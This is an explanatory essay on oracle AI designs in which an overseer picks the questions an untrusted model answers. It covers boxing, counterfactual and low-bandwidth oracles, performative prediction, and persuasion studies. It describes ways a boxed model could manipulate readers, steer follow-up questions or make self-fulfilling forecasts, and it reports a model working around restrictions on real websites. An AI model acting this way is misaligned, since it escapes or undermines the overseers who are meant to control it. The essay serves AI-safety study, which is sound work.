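# Letting only the overseer choose the questions an untrusted AI model answers

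## What it means for the overseer to choose the questions

Some proposals for using advanced AI safely allow an AI system only to answer questions, and have someone else choose the questions. The system may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. These proposals mostly try to let people get useful answers from the system without first correcting the misalignment.

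The overseer is the trusted person or program that chooses the questions and decides what to do with the answers. It can be a human, a weaker program that people understand well, or a few lines of code that read questions off a list. The untrusted model is an AI system that may have aims of its own and may choose its answers to serve them. It is untrusted because the overseer doesn't know whether it is honest, so even a perfectly honest model stays untrusted until someone can show that it is honest.

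Overseers usually consult a model they do not trust because it can work out things they cannot. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, describe a weaker but trusted judge trying to get useful work from a powerful untrusted model. They also point out that people most want help from AI where expert judgment is unreliable or scarce, but it takes human judgment to know whether the AI is reliable there.

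AI companies already face this trap. In the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported that many employees of the two companies doubt that anyone can safely release their strongest internal models, and that researchers have found no technical solution for controlling them. One option under debate is to keep such models for internal use, but someone inside the company would still have to decide what to ask the model and how far to believe its answers.

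Designs that restrict a model to answering questions have so far existed mainly as proposals and experiments. Many of them belong to scalable oversight, the study of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

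### Oracles and episodes

An oracle is an AI system whose only permitted action is to answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) use the word this way in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, and LessWrong's wiki entry *Oracle AI* credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The proposal is older than today's chatbots and is usually combined with boxing, which means cutting the system off from the world except for the channel that carries its answers.

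Complexity theorists, who study how much computation a problem requires, use the word "oracle" differently. Their oracle is a source of answers that a computation can consult in a single step, without any account of how the source arrives at them. AI safety research uses both senses, so the oracle is sometimes the trusted party instead of the untrusted AI. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), for example, the oracle represents human judgment. The powerful models predict what people would say, and the weak verifier asks actual people. More recent papers also use the complexity theorists' sense. Guan, Kalai and colleagues write of "oracle-aided computation" in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026), and *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) has "low-degree oracles". Here, "oracle" always means the question-answering AI. "Black-box function" means the complexity theorists'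 kind of oracle, a source of answers, such as human judgment or a database, whose workings a proof cannot inspect.

Many AI systems are trained with reward, a score that makes some answers more likely and others less likely. An episode is the time from a question to the last event that can affect the reward for its answer. Suppose a firm asks an oracle which stock will do best over the coming week, and scores the reply on the week's prices. The episode then lasts a week, and the reply's effects during that week can influence its score.

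Engineers also use "episode" more loosely, for any natural-looking unit such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. Carlsmith, in *Two concepts of an "episode"*, a section of the report *Scheming AIs* (2023), warns against assuming that the two uses coincide. A developer can call each conversation an episode while the training process still rewards the model for what happens in later ones. This matters particularly for oracles because, as Armstrong and O'Rourke point out, an oracle with a stake in many questions might give a series of answers that are each safe alone but dangerous together.

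Carlsmith cautions that in any design with a short episode, the model can still end up caring about what happens after the episode, even though training directly encourages only what pays off within it. For example, a model trained to collect gold coins for ten minutes may learn to want gold coins forever, and it would earn much the same reward as a model that wanted them only for those ten minutes.

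### Four powers and eight drug candidates

Suppose a small laboratory has eight drug candidates, A to H, and enough money to test one of them in animals. Its director, the overseer, asks an untrusted model which one to test. The phrase "the overseer chooses the questions" covers four powers that a design can assign separately.

One of the overseer's powers is to write the first question. "Which candidate is most likely to lower blood pressure?" and "Which candidate is least likely to harm the liver?" may have different correct answers, so whoever words the question decides which answer the laboratory will hear.

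The director also chooses the follow-up questions. Once the model has named candidate C, the director can ask for the evidence, ask what would count against C, or stop. The director might write all the follow-ups beforehand or use adaptive questions, which are chosen in light of earlier answers. It is easy to let the model make this choice without noticing. For example, if a chatbot ends its reply by suggesting what to look at next and the user says yes, the chatbot has chosen the follow-up.

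The overseer can also limit how much the model conveys by fixing the form of the answer. A single letter from A to H carries three bits of information (2³ = 8), while a ten-page memo carries many thousands and leaves room for rhetoric, omissions and instructions. As Armstrong and O'Rourke observe, the list of permitted answers also partly defines the question. If the list has only the letters A to H, the director is asking which of the eight options is best. Adding "none of these" means the director is also asking whether to run a test at all, even if the wording of the question stays the same.

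The director still decides what happens with the answer, and can order the animal test, get a second opinion or throw the answer away. Some designs give this decision to a program. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a deployment layer that can release a prediction, withhold it, or check it for likely harm before releasing it. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) deliberately separates this decision from the choice of follow-up questions. A human reviewer can adapt the questions to the conversation, but the rule for accepting the model's claim is fixed before the conversation begins.

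The laboratory could distribute these powers in several ways:

| Arrangement | First question | Follow-ups | Form of the answer | Use of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model returns one letter | Overseer | None | Overseer | Overseer |
| The model writes a memo and the director questions it | Overseer | Overseer | Model | Overseer |
| The model writes a memo and proposes each next topic | Overseer | Model, in effect | Model | Overseer |
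| The model returns one letter and software orders that test | Overseer | None | Overseer | Nobody, once the letter arrives |

In every row the director asks and the model answers, but the risks are quite different. The clearest case is the software that orders the test. The model still only names a letter, but each letter now triggers a purchase and an experiment, so an oracle connected this way is in practice an agent with eight available actions.

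### Two reasons to keep the questions in trusted hands

The more obvious benefit is that the model has fewer ways to act. An AI agent with an email account, a budget and control of laboratory equipment can do damage in more ways than anyone could list in advance. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) argues that an oracle can influence the world only through its user. This leaves the overseer with one channel to watch, and controlling the questions narrows it further. For example, a model that may only choose among eight compounds cannot propose a plan for reorganising the laboratory.

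The overseer can also test a claim with questions the model did not foresee. Suppose the model's memo supports candidate C with forty measurements, all of which can be checked in the laboratory's own records, and the director has time to look up ten. The model has to commit to all forty before it learns which ten the director will pick. If the director picks at random, the chance of missing every false measurement is about 3.5 per cent when ten of the forty are false, and 75 per cent when only one is. Random checking is therefore much more likely to expose a claim that depends on many falsehoods than a claim that depends on just one.

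Unexpected questions are of little use unless the overseer can check the answers against something. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a conference organiser who wants to know whether an AI model's schedule contains any clashes. The organiser writes out the complete list of requirements before the conversation starts, picks from it at random, and compares each reply with fixed records, so nothing the model says can alter what the organiser checks. Asking the model to explain itself may help the organiser decide where to look, but the reply does not count as evidence. Without independent records, an overseer can at best use unexpected questions to find that a model has contradicted itself. Computer scientists have turned the general idea into proof systems with two formal guarantees, soundness (a false claim is rarely accepted) and completeness (a true claim, honestly defended, is nearly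 always accepted).

These two benefits conflict. A one-letter answer leaves the model almost no room to manoeuvre, but it also leaves the director almost nothing to question. The memo contains forty things for the director to check, but the model has ten pages in which to be persuasive. Much of the difference between the designs is in how they balance the two benefits.

### Four routes by which influence returns

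Restricting a model to answering questions cannot remove its influence, because people ask questions in order to be influenced by the answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that even an AI in a perfect box can still affect the world through its answers. It could do so by four routes, none of which requires it to break out of the box.

The model can use the content of its answers to serve its own aims. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention feigned benevolence, blackmail and bribery, along with answers whose effects are too subtle for the reader to notice. A model aiming to make the laboratory fail could deliberately name a toxic candidate, F, and the director would spend the whole budget finding out that it is toxic. That answer is only one letter long, so a strict answer format reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

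**An answer can steer the next question.** Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, named the general phenomenon of an algorithm changing the distribution of its own inputs. They had in mind content recommendation systems, whose choices of what to show can change users' tastes or drive some users away. In the laboratory, the memo might mention a faint sign of liver damage in candidate B, and the director might spend the afternoon asking about B and never reach the thin evidence for C. Writing the list of questions in advance would prevent this, but the director would have to ignore real warning signs as well as planted ones.

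**A question can reveal what the overseer wants.** Armstrong and O'Rourke note that a sufficiently intelligent oracle could deduce its users' aim without being told. They count this as an advantage because it lets people ask for things they cannot specify precisely. But a model that means to flatter or deceive can make the same inference. A director who asks whether candidate C is "still worth pursuing after two years of work" has revealed which answer would be welcome. The overseer gives the model this information by asking the question, and every further question may reveal a little more.

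If the laboratory rewards the model whenever the candidate it named does well, the reward depends on what happens after someone reads the answer. The model may then get the most reward by naming whichever candidate would benefit most from the laboratory's money and attention, regardless of its chemistry. The result is a self-fulfilling prediction, which comes true because people read it and act on it. Letting the model choose its own wording makes this worse, because according to *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), an oracle with that freedom may well pick the wording that makes its answer self-fulfilling.

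Even a model that starts without a hidden aim can acquire one through the rewards used in training. Bengio and colleagues argue that rewarding outputs for their downstream effects on the people who evaluate them creates pressure towards outputs that steer the world instead of informing the user. Choosing the questions protects only partly against this, because the problem is how the developers score the answers. The overseer can at least avoid the worst questions, which for Armstrong and O'Rourke are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it. The drug question comes close to that. The laboratory will never get results from the seven candidates it passes over, so the director can't compare them with the one the model chose.

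## The question-answering machine in a box

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote the fullest early study of oracles, *Thinking inside the box*. They examined a common first response to hearing that a very capable AI might be dangerous, which is to lock it in a computer, ask it questions, and leave all the acting to humans. They found the available safeguards discouraging, but thought that an oracle, while still potentially dangerous, might be safer than an AI that is free to act.

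### The 2012 design

The oracle they describe runs on a computer in a single place. Its operators can switch it off and restart it without destroying the hardware, and they keep its background knowledge in a separate read-only store that they can connect or remove. Most of the safeguards depend on these assumptions. Today's language models don't meet the assumption about separate knowledge, because training stores what they know in the same billions of numbers that enable them to reason. Operators therefore can't simply disconnect that knowledge.

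Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom want every conceivable physical barrier in place before anyone starts writing the AI's code. They consider this necessary for any oracle but not sufficient, because physical barriers don't restrict what the oracle tells people.

Operators could also restrict what the oracle knows, for example by hiding its source code from it, or by giving it a large library of stored data while blocking the live internet. The paper gives both measures only weak support. A capable system may infer the hidden facts from harmless-looking ones, and nobody knows how little information it would need to become dangerous. Nobody can quantify the safety gained by blocking the internet either, because nobody knows all the ways an oracle could influence the world from inside its box.

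The three researchers worry more about the people who talk to the oracle than about the hardware. They expect operators to grow careless if nothing goes wrong for a while. They also expect operators to be tempted, since an oracle could prove its worth with excellent investment or medical advice, then promise much more in return for a little freedom. Choosing people of high integrity would not solve this, because nobody can measure a person's resistance to superhuman temptation. The researchers would prefer to bind the questioners with strict rules, isolate them from the outside world while they work, and pick people who have no authority to grant the oracle anything.

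That isolation will never be complete, so the paper adds rewinding, or restoring the oracle to a saved earlier state after each conversation. This prevents the oracle from spending weeks learning how to influence a particular person. But rewinding clears only the oracle's memory. In the laboratory with eight drug candidates, a director who read a warning about candidate B on Monday still remembers it on Tuesday, and the restored oracle may be able to guess fairly accurately from Tuesday's questions what it said the day before.

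The last safeguard is to compare several oracles. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest giving them different motivations, which would make it harder for them to settle on the same lie, and preventing them from passing messages to one another through their answers. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes oracles with slightly different code and information, and a simple mechanism that shows people an answer only if all the oracles agree. He expects this to reduce the danger of manipulation only slightly.

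How informative the oracles' agreement is depends on why they might lie. If three oracles each named one of the eight candidates at random, all three would name the same one only once in 64 times, so agreement would be informative. But if all three stood to gain from the laboratory choosing candidate F, they could agree on F every time without communicating. Even oracles with quite different aims might all benefit from, for example, more computing power. The 2012 paper therefore treats such comparisons as useful evidence about an oracle's honesty but does not rely on them for protection.

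### Questions the researchers would not ask

The people who choose the questions can also refuse to ask some of them. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom would avoid any question that requires social manipulation or leaves room for it. For example, they think it unsafe to ask how best to defeat a rival company, nation or philosophy. A good answer would be a plan for manipulating people, so the oracle would have to practise the skill that makes it dangerous.

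According to the paper, requests for new technology seem safer, but a design could be a Trojan horse, a machine with a hidden destructive purpose or a hidden way for the oracle to communicate. If the oracle were much better at engineering than people, they couldn't expect to find the trick. The paper therefore favors asking for small improvements to existing technology. It considers questions of pure knowledge, such as whether a scientific theory is correct, safer still.

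Broad goals are also dangerous because the oracle may answer the literal question and ignore everything the questioner took for granted. If asked how to end human suffering, for example, it could suggest many methods that nobody would want. The paper recommends asking how to turn particular resources into food and move it to particular places with few side effects, rather than asking how to prevent starvation.

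Even a true and harmless answer can cause trouble once people know it. The paper's example is a proven cure for ageing that spreads around the world in minutes and causes political turmoil. The paper proposes that a varied group of experts, working somewhat like a Nobel Prize committee, should consider an answer's consequences before anyone asks the question.

By these standards, the laboratory's question about blood pressure is fairly safe, but "How can we get our drug approved before our competitor's?" is not. But the safest questions are often the ones people need the least help with. A firm that could ask only for small improvements would give up much of what makes a superhuman adviser attractive.

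### Why a perfect box is not enough

Suppose that the physical barriers never fail. The argument that an oracle could still be dangerous has five premises:

1. People build an oracle in order to act on its answers.
2. Different answers therefore lead to different events outside the box.
3. The oracle can predict, at least roughly, which answers lead to which events.
4. The oracle prefers some of those events to others.
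5. The reader cannot reliably distinguish an answer chosen because it is true from an answer chosen for its effects.

If all five hold, the oracle can steer events towards outcomes it prefers without breaking any rule of its confinement. Anyone who thinks confinement is enough has to reject at least one of the five.

People will almost certainly act on the answers, since an oracle that everyone ignored would be useless. It is less certain that the oracle can predict its readers, particularly if it is weak or knows little about people. But Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom point out that a useful oracle needs some of this ability. A full technical answer with every caveat would confuse most readers, so the oracle has to simplify, and to simplify well it must anticipate how people will interpret its answer. It could use the same skill to manipulate them. For this reason, the paper suggests starting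 with yes-or-no answers, an approach that designers of low-bandwidth oracles have since developed.

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, illustrated the point about prediction in 1993 by imagining a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the captors. Vinge thought that the prisoner, given years of their own time, could surely devise helpful advice that would incidentally lead to freedom. This prisoner has both time to plan and a motive to escape. Operators could reduce an AI's time to plan by limiting the computation spent on each question. Removing the motive is harder. Later designs that aim to do so include counterfactual oracles, whose reward does not depend on what readers do, and Scientist AI, a predictor trained to have no stake in its answers.

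How well a reader can detect manipulation depends heavily on the question. A reader can check an oracle's multiplication with a calculator, whatever the oracle's motive, but its advice on which research programme to fund is much harder to check. The argument also does not cover how much the oracle can influence the reader, and an oracle that can only name one of eight drugs cannot influence the reader very much.

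Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, recommends in *Human Compatible* (2019) that if people knew superintelligence was only a decade away, they should build an oracle with no internet access and restricted answers rather than a general-purpose agent. But he warns that such an oracle would have an incentive to escape, both to get more computing power and to control which questions people ask it. Even an oracle that aims only to answer correctly could have a reason to interfere with the overseer's choice of questions, because it does best when they are easy.

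### The AI-box games

The best-known attempt to test whether a person could resist a boxed AI was a series of role-playing games. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, was arguing with people who said no AI could talk them into releasing it. He offered to play the AI in a private text chat while the other person played the gatekeeper, and to pay a small sum if the gatekeeper had not let him out by the end.

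Under the rules he published after the first two games, the players agree on a minimum length beforehand, and he recommends at least two hours. The gatekeeper must keep talking for that long but may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. The gatekeeper may also drop out of character. The AI player may lie, and decides the result of any test the gatekeeper claims to run on the AI. But the AI player may not offer real money or make real threats, and wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly decides to release the AI. Neither player may reveal anything except who won unless both agree.

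Yudkowsky won the first two games, in March and July 2002, with $10 and $20 at stake. In the essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008), he reported three more, which he played after people began offering stakes of thousands of dollars. He won one and lost two, then stopped, partly because he disliked how he behaved when he started to lose.

The secrecy of the transcripts makes the result very hard to interpret. Yudkowsky wanted to stop people from reading a transcript and deciding that they would have held out, but without transcripts nobody can tell whether the winning arguments would work on a real gatekeeper. When a mailing list member objected that the AI player might lie about following the rules, Yudkowsky (2002) replied that the gatekeeper has the final say on whether the AI player followed them, and also announces any release. This addresses cheating by the AI player, but outsiders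 still have to rely entirely on the two players' accounts.

The five results show little, even if outsiders accept them all. Three wins in five is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent, and Yudkowsky played the AI each time, against volunteers. He calls the games strictly anecdotal evidence. They do show that some people who couldn't imagine giving in did so within hours, which is a reason to distrust that kind of confidence.

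The games also differ from a well-run oracle in ways that make escape easier. The gatekeeper has sole authority to release the AI, which Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom would not give the questioner. The AI player can raise any subject, so the overseer does not control the conversation. Other differences make escape harder in the games. Accepting the AI's blueprint for a dangerous machine does not count as a release, although a real oracle might need nothing more to escape. A real gatekeeper would also have to hold out for far longer than two hours, against a system that may be much more capable than any human player.

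### What experiments on persuasion have measured

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI systems can change people's minds through text, in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the main design, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who voted on which issues to use, researched them beforehand and competed for cash prizes.

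The AI systems still won. Forty-three of the debaters then came back for coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The researchers also tested an AI restricted to roughly the debaters' message length and typing speed. The table gives the change in agreement compared with people who had chatted about something non-political.

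| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Change in agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 9.7 |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 | About 9.7 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | 13.9 |

The restricted AI is the most interesting row for an overseer who controls the form of the answer. Short, slow messages eliminated the AI's lead over the coached debaters, but it kept about 70 per cent of its persuasive effect. Hackenburg and colleagues think the lead came mainly from the quantity of information. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12, and the number of claims predicted persuasion well across humans and AIs. Accuracy mattered much less. Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's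 claims were false.

That is a problem for an overseer who judges a memo by how convincing it feels. But these participants were chatting about policy in an online survey. An overseer with access to records can check a sample of the claims, and the experiments do not measure how persuasive the AI would be to someone who does that.

In another experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 and professional fundraisers ask people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised donations by an average of 21 pence per person and the fundraisers by 7 pence. When the researchers contacted people from the policy experiments again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. This fading protects an overseer less than it protects voters, because an overseer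 may have to act on an answer the same afternoon.

An overseer knows that the model is untrusted, but evidence on whether such a warning helps is mixed. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations that reduce belief in conspiracy theories, found no detectable loss of effect when participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. An AI told only to supply facts and counterarguments also did about as well as one that was trying to persuade. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosure did reduce persuasion on British policy issues. One version of its warning showed participants the chatbot's exact instructions before they started. An overseer has no such document for a model's hidden aims, so they can be suspicious without knowing what the model is trying to persuade them of.

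Covert persuasion in everyday use looks much weaker. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to use a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, an ordinary chatbot, or an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no policy question, these effects amount to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points.

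The covert chatbot could try to persuade its user only when the user raised the right subject, much as an oracle depends on being asked the right question. This gives some support to letting the overseer choose the topics. But the covert and open setups differed in both how hidden the persuasion was and how much of it people received, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered. Also, an overseer who asks about the thing the oracle is trying to influence is in a position closer to that of a user in the open setup.

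Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI systems were superhumanly persuasive in practice, the effects would be visible by now, and that they aren't. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also doubts that the advantage carries over outside the laboratory. One likely reason is that few voters will spend fifteen minutes reading a chatbot's case for a tax policy. Reading an AI's arguments at length is part of an overseer's job, so the laboratory results are more relevant to oracles than to elections. However, the experiments measured opinions, and persuading an expert of a false technical claim may be different and harder.

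### Why developers build agents instead

Even a safe oracle would be of limited use if everyone preferred to build something else. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes this case against tool AIs, systems such as oracles that only compute while humans approve and carry out every action. It argues that agents will be more valuable economically because they needn't wait for a person at each step, and that they will also become more intelligent because a system that can choose its own data, experiments and computations learns more from the same resources.

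The oracle's own advice may add to the pressure. *Tools want to become agents* considers a case where someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available. One of those resources is the AI itself, which is clever and fast, so the best plan may be to put the AI in charge of carrying it out. The AI could recommend this without any hidden wish for freedom, and the recommendation may even be correct.

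One reply is that the two kinds of system can specialise. A model acquires much of its ability by learning to predict a fixed body of text, which involves no action in the world, so a tool need not be much less intelligent than an agent. This reply has become weaker as developers have added more training in which models are rewarded for carrying out tasks. A better reply is that speed often doesn't matter, which I think most drug developers would recognise. If an animal test takes three months, spending an afternoon asking the oracle which drug to test adds little delay. The same holds for other rare and expensive decisions, but not for writing software, where a model may take hundreds of small steps in an hour.

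The objection has held up well as a prediction about products. The leading models of late 2026 work as agents, alone or in teams. *Aren't AIs just tools?* explains that companies make their models agentic because it is good business and users want it. It adds that training a system to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, so developers may not be able to keep a system a docile tool just by deciding to.

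### Network isolation in late 2026

AI companies have nevertheless returned to one part of boxing, which is keeping models off the internet. In October, Campbell reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) that the company made this change after a series of incidents. The following month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) set out a policy of keeping models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) during research. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), OpenAI's systems automatically stop a job if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

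Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations in October 2026. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, the company reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

These measures confine agents, which can still write programs, run them and try one approach after another inside a sandbox. OpenAI's ban on internet access applies to training, not to the products it sells. Blocking the network closes the route used in the recent incidents. Any further safety it adds is as hard to quantify as it was in 2012, because staff still read what the models write and use it to decide what to do next.

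## Oracles that earn nothing by manipulating the reader

Isolation limits what a model can reach, but the model may still gain from how people react to its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed two designs to deal with this. Their counterfactual oracle gains nothing from people's reactions, and their low-bandwidth oracle can't give the answers that would let it gain from them.

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and cares only about reward, and that at least one possible answer would lead people to release it, which would bring it the highest reward of all. An unrestricted oracle of this kind gives that answer. They preferred designs that work in this hardest case because nobody knows how capable AI will become or how easily its answers could manipulate people. Such designs should also work in easier cases.

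### The counterfactual oracle

Suppose the overseer always switched the oracle off before reading its answer. The oracle would have no reason to manipulate anyone, because nothing that happened afterwards could earn it a reward. But it would have no reason to answer well either. The counterfactual oracle solves this by earning rewards only for answers that nobody reads:

1. The overseer asks about a measurable quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months, and the oracle gives an answer o.
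2. A random process decides whether an erasure event, E, occurs. Its probability is small, perhaps one in a hundred.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, which ends the episode. Only then do people read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the true value of F, and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

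The reward is therefore R = I_E × S(F, o), where I_E is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the highest expected score by reporting the expected value of F.

The most familiar proper scoring rule is −(F − o)², the squared error with a minus sign. Suppose a company's profit, F, will be either 4 or 8 with equal probability, so its expected value is 6. A forecast of o = 6 is always wrong by 2 and scores −4. A forecast of o = 8 scores 0 half the time and −16 the other half, averaging −8. In general, the expected score is minus the variance of F, minus the squared distance between o and the expected value of F. The forecaster controls only the distance, so it does best by setting o to the expected value. Armstrong and O'Rourke also give a general formula, S = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o), which is a proper scoring rule for any strictly convex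 differentiable function g.

This reasoning fails if the forecast can change F, because the forecaster can then raise the score by changing the world. Erasure prevents this because nobody reads o in any episode that can earn a reward, so o has no effect on F. This means E(F | E, o) = E(F | E), where the E outside the brackets means "expected value". The oracle's best answer is therefore E(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. Making erasures rarer shrinks every expected reward by the same factor, so it doesn't change which answer is best.

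### Forecasting the profits of 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network as a counterfactual oracle for 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the forecast, company number i earns 26 − i, so profits range from 25 down to 0. If people read it, investors and customers respond, and the company earns 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60 per cent of the forecast.

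Company 20 would earn 6 if nobody read a forecast. If the oracle publishes a forecast of 6, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A forecast of 7.8 would also be wrong, because the company would then earn 4.2 + 0.6 × 7.8 = 8.88. The forecast p that comes true satisfies p = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6p, so 0.4p = 4.2 and p = 10.5.

| What the oracle earns its reward for | Its forecast | What the company then earns |
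|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when nobody reads the forecast (counterfactual oracle) | 6 | 7.8 |
| Accuracy after publication, with any number allowed | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Accuracy after publication, with only whole numbers allowed (a low-bandwidth oracle) | 10 or 11 | 10.2 or 10.8 |

If the oracle answers in whole numbers, 10 and 11 both miss by 0.2 and get the same reward. The oracle can therefore pick either one, and its choice changes what the company earns.

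In the experiment, the network learned only from erased episodes, and its error in those episodes fell to zero. Its published forecasts were still too low, because each company earned 30 per cent more than the published figure. A network this small cannot plan to manipulate anyone, so the experiment provides little evidence about safety. But it does show a drawback of the design, which is that the forecasts describe a world where nobody reads them. An investor who wants to know how strong the company is without publicity might prefer the forecast of 6, but it would mislead anyone who needs to know next year's profit.

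### Why rewarding accuracy can reward manipulation

Researchers call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it describes. Self-fulfilling predictions are the best-known kind. In *Capital Markets and Oracles*, Levmore (2026) gives the example of a central bank whose recession forecast leads firms to build fewer factories, which makes a recession more likely. According to the survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), performative predictions occur whenever a model makes predictions about people.

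One might expect an oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts to at least choose forecasts that come true. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that it generally won't. In their example, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability p of a run on a bank, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The true probability then becomes p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9). Three forecasts come true, but none of them has the smallest average squared error:

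| Published chance of a bank run | Resulting chance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

This oracle's most accurate forecast is that a run is certain, because announcing it nearly guarantees one. The oracle need not want to harm the bank. Squared error is smallest when outcomes are predictable, so the reward favours forecasts that make them predictable. Even an oracle restricted to forecasts that come true would get the same score for forecasting a 10 per cent chance of a run as for 90 per cent, although the bank would much prefer 10.

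Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast almost never exactly matches the probability that results from it. For yes-or-no questions, they could design scoring rules that bring the two as close as desired, provided the forecast's influence is bounded. They proved that this is impossible with more than two outcomes.

The counterfactual oracle avoids the problem by receiving no reward in the episodes where it has influence. But Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that people who ask a question intend to read the answer, so a forecast for the world where they don't is about the wrong world. He accepts that answers will influence people, but considers it dangerous to let the oracle choose among several answers that would all come true, such as the three for the bank.

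He proposes that the oracle report a range chosen by a rule fixed in advance. The rule selects the smallest range that stays correct even if readers settle on just part of it. In simple cases, this range runs from the outcome if readers had no information to the self-fulfilling value they would eventually reach from there. For company 20, it would be 6 to 10.5. The oracle has nothing left to choose, but readers get a vaguer answer. The method also needs estimates of how people would react to every possible report, and outcomes only show how they reacted to the published one.

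Another way to remove the influence is to ask for conditional forecasts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of Covid-19, where a forecast of many cases may lead a government to impose social distancing, which makes the forecast wrong. The forecaster can instead predict the number of cases with distancing and the number without it. If the forecasts affect cases only through the government's decision, neither forecast can change the outcome it predicts.

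However, the oracle may still be able to influence the decision. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) explains this with a two-action example that fits the drug laboratory. Suppose candidate C has a 50 per cent chance of working and candidate F has a 25 per cent chance. The oracle's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happens. If it answers honestly, the director tests C, and the expected score is −0.69. If it falsely gives C only a 20 per cent chance, the director tests F instead, and nobody discovers the lie because C is never tested. The expected score rises to −0.56 because F's result is easier to predict than C's.

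Hudson proposes asking at least two predictors and rewarding each with its own score minus the average score of the others. A predictor then gains nothing by steering the director towards an easy case, because prediction becomes easier for its rivals too. Hudson proved that this restores honest forecasts for the chosen action when every predictor knows the true probabilities. In toy experiments, training with these rewards also removed manipulation that models had already learned. The rewards always add up to the same total, so two predictors can't both gain by colluding unless they have goals other than the score.

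### The low-bandwidth oracle

A low-bandwidth oracle must choose its answer from a list of permitted ones. People always read the answer, so the design works only if nothing on the list would lead to the oracle's release. In the strictest version, the list contains only "yes" and "no". To allow more varied answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and permitting only shorter ones. They don't explain how to make that estimate, which is a serious gap in a design meant for an arbitrarily intelligent oracle.

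The reward must depend only on events within a single episode. For example, the overseer could ask which of eight shares will rise most this week. At the end of the week, the overseer would give the model a reward of (|L| − r)/(|L| − 1), where |L| is the number of permitted answers and r is the chosen share's rank. The model would get 1 for choosing the best share, 5/7 for the third best, and 0 for the worst.

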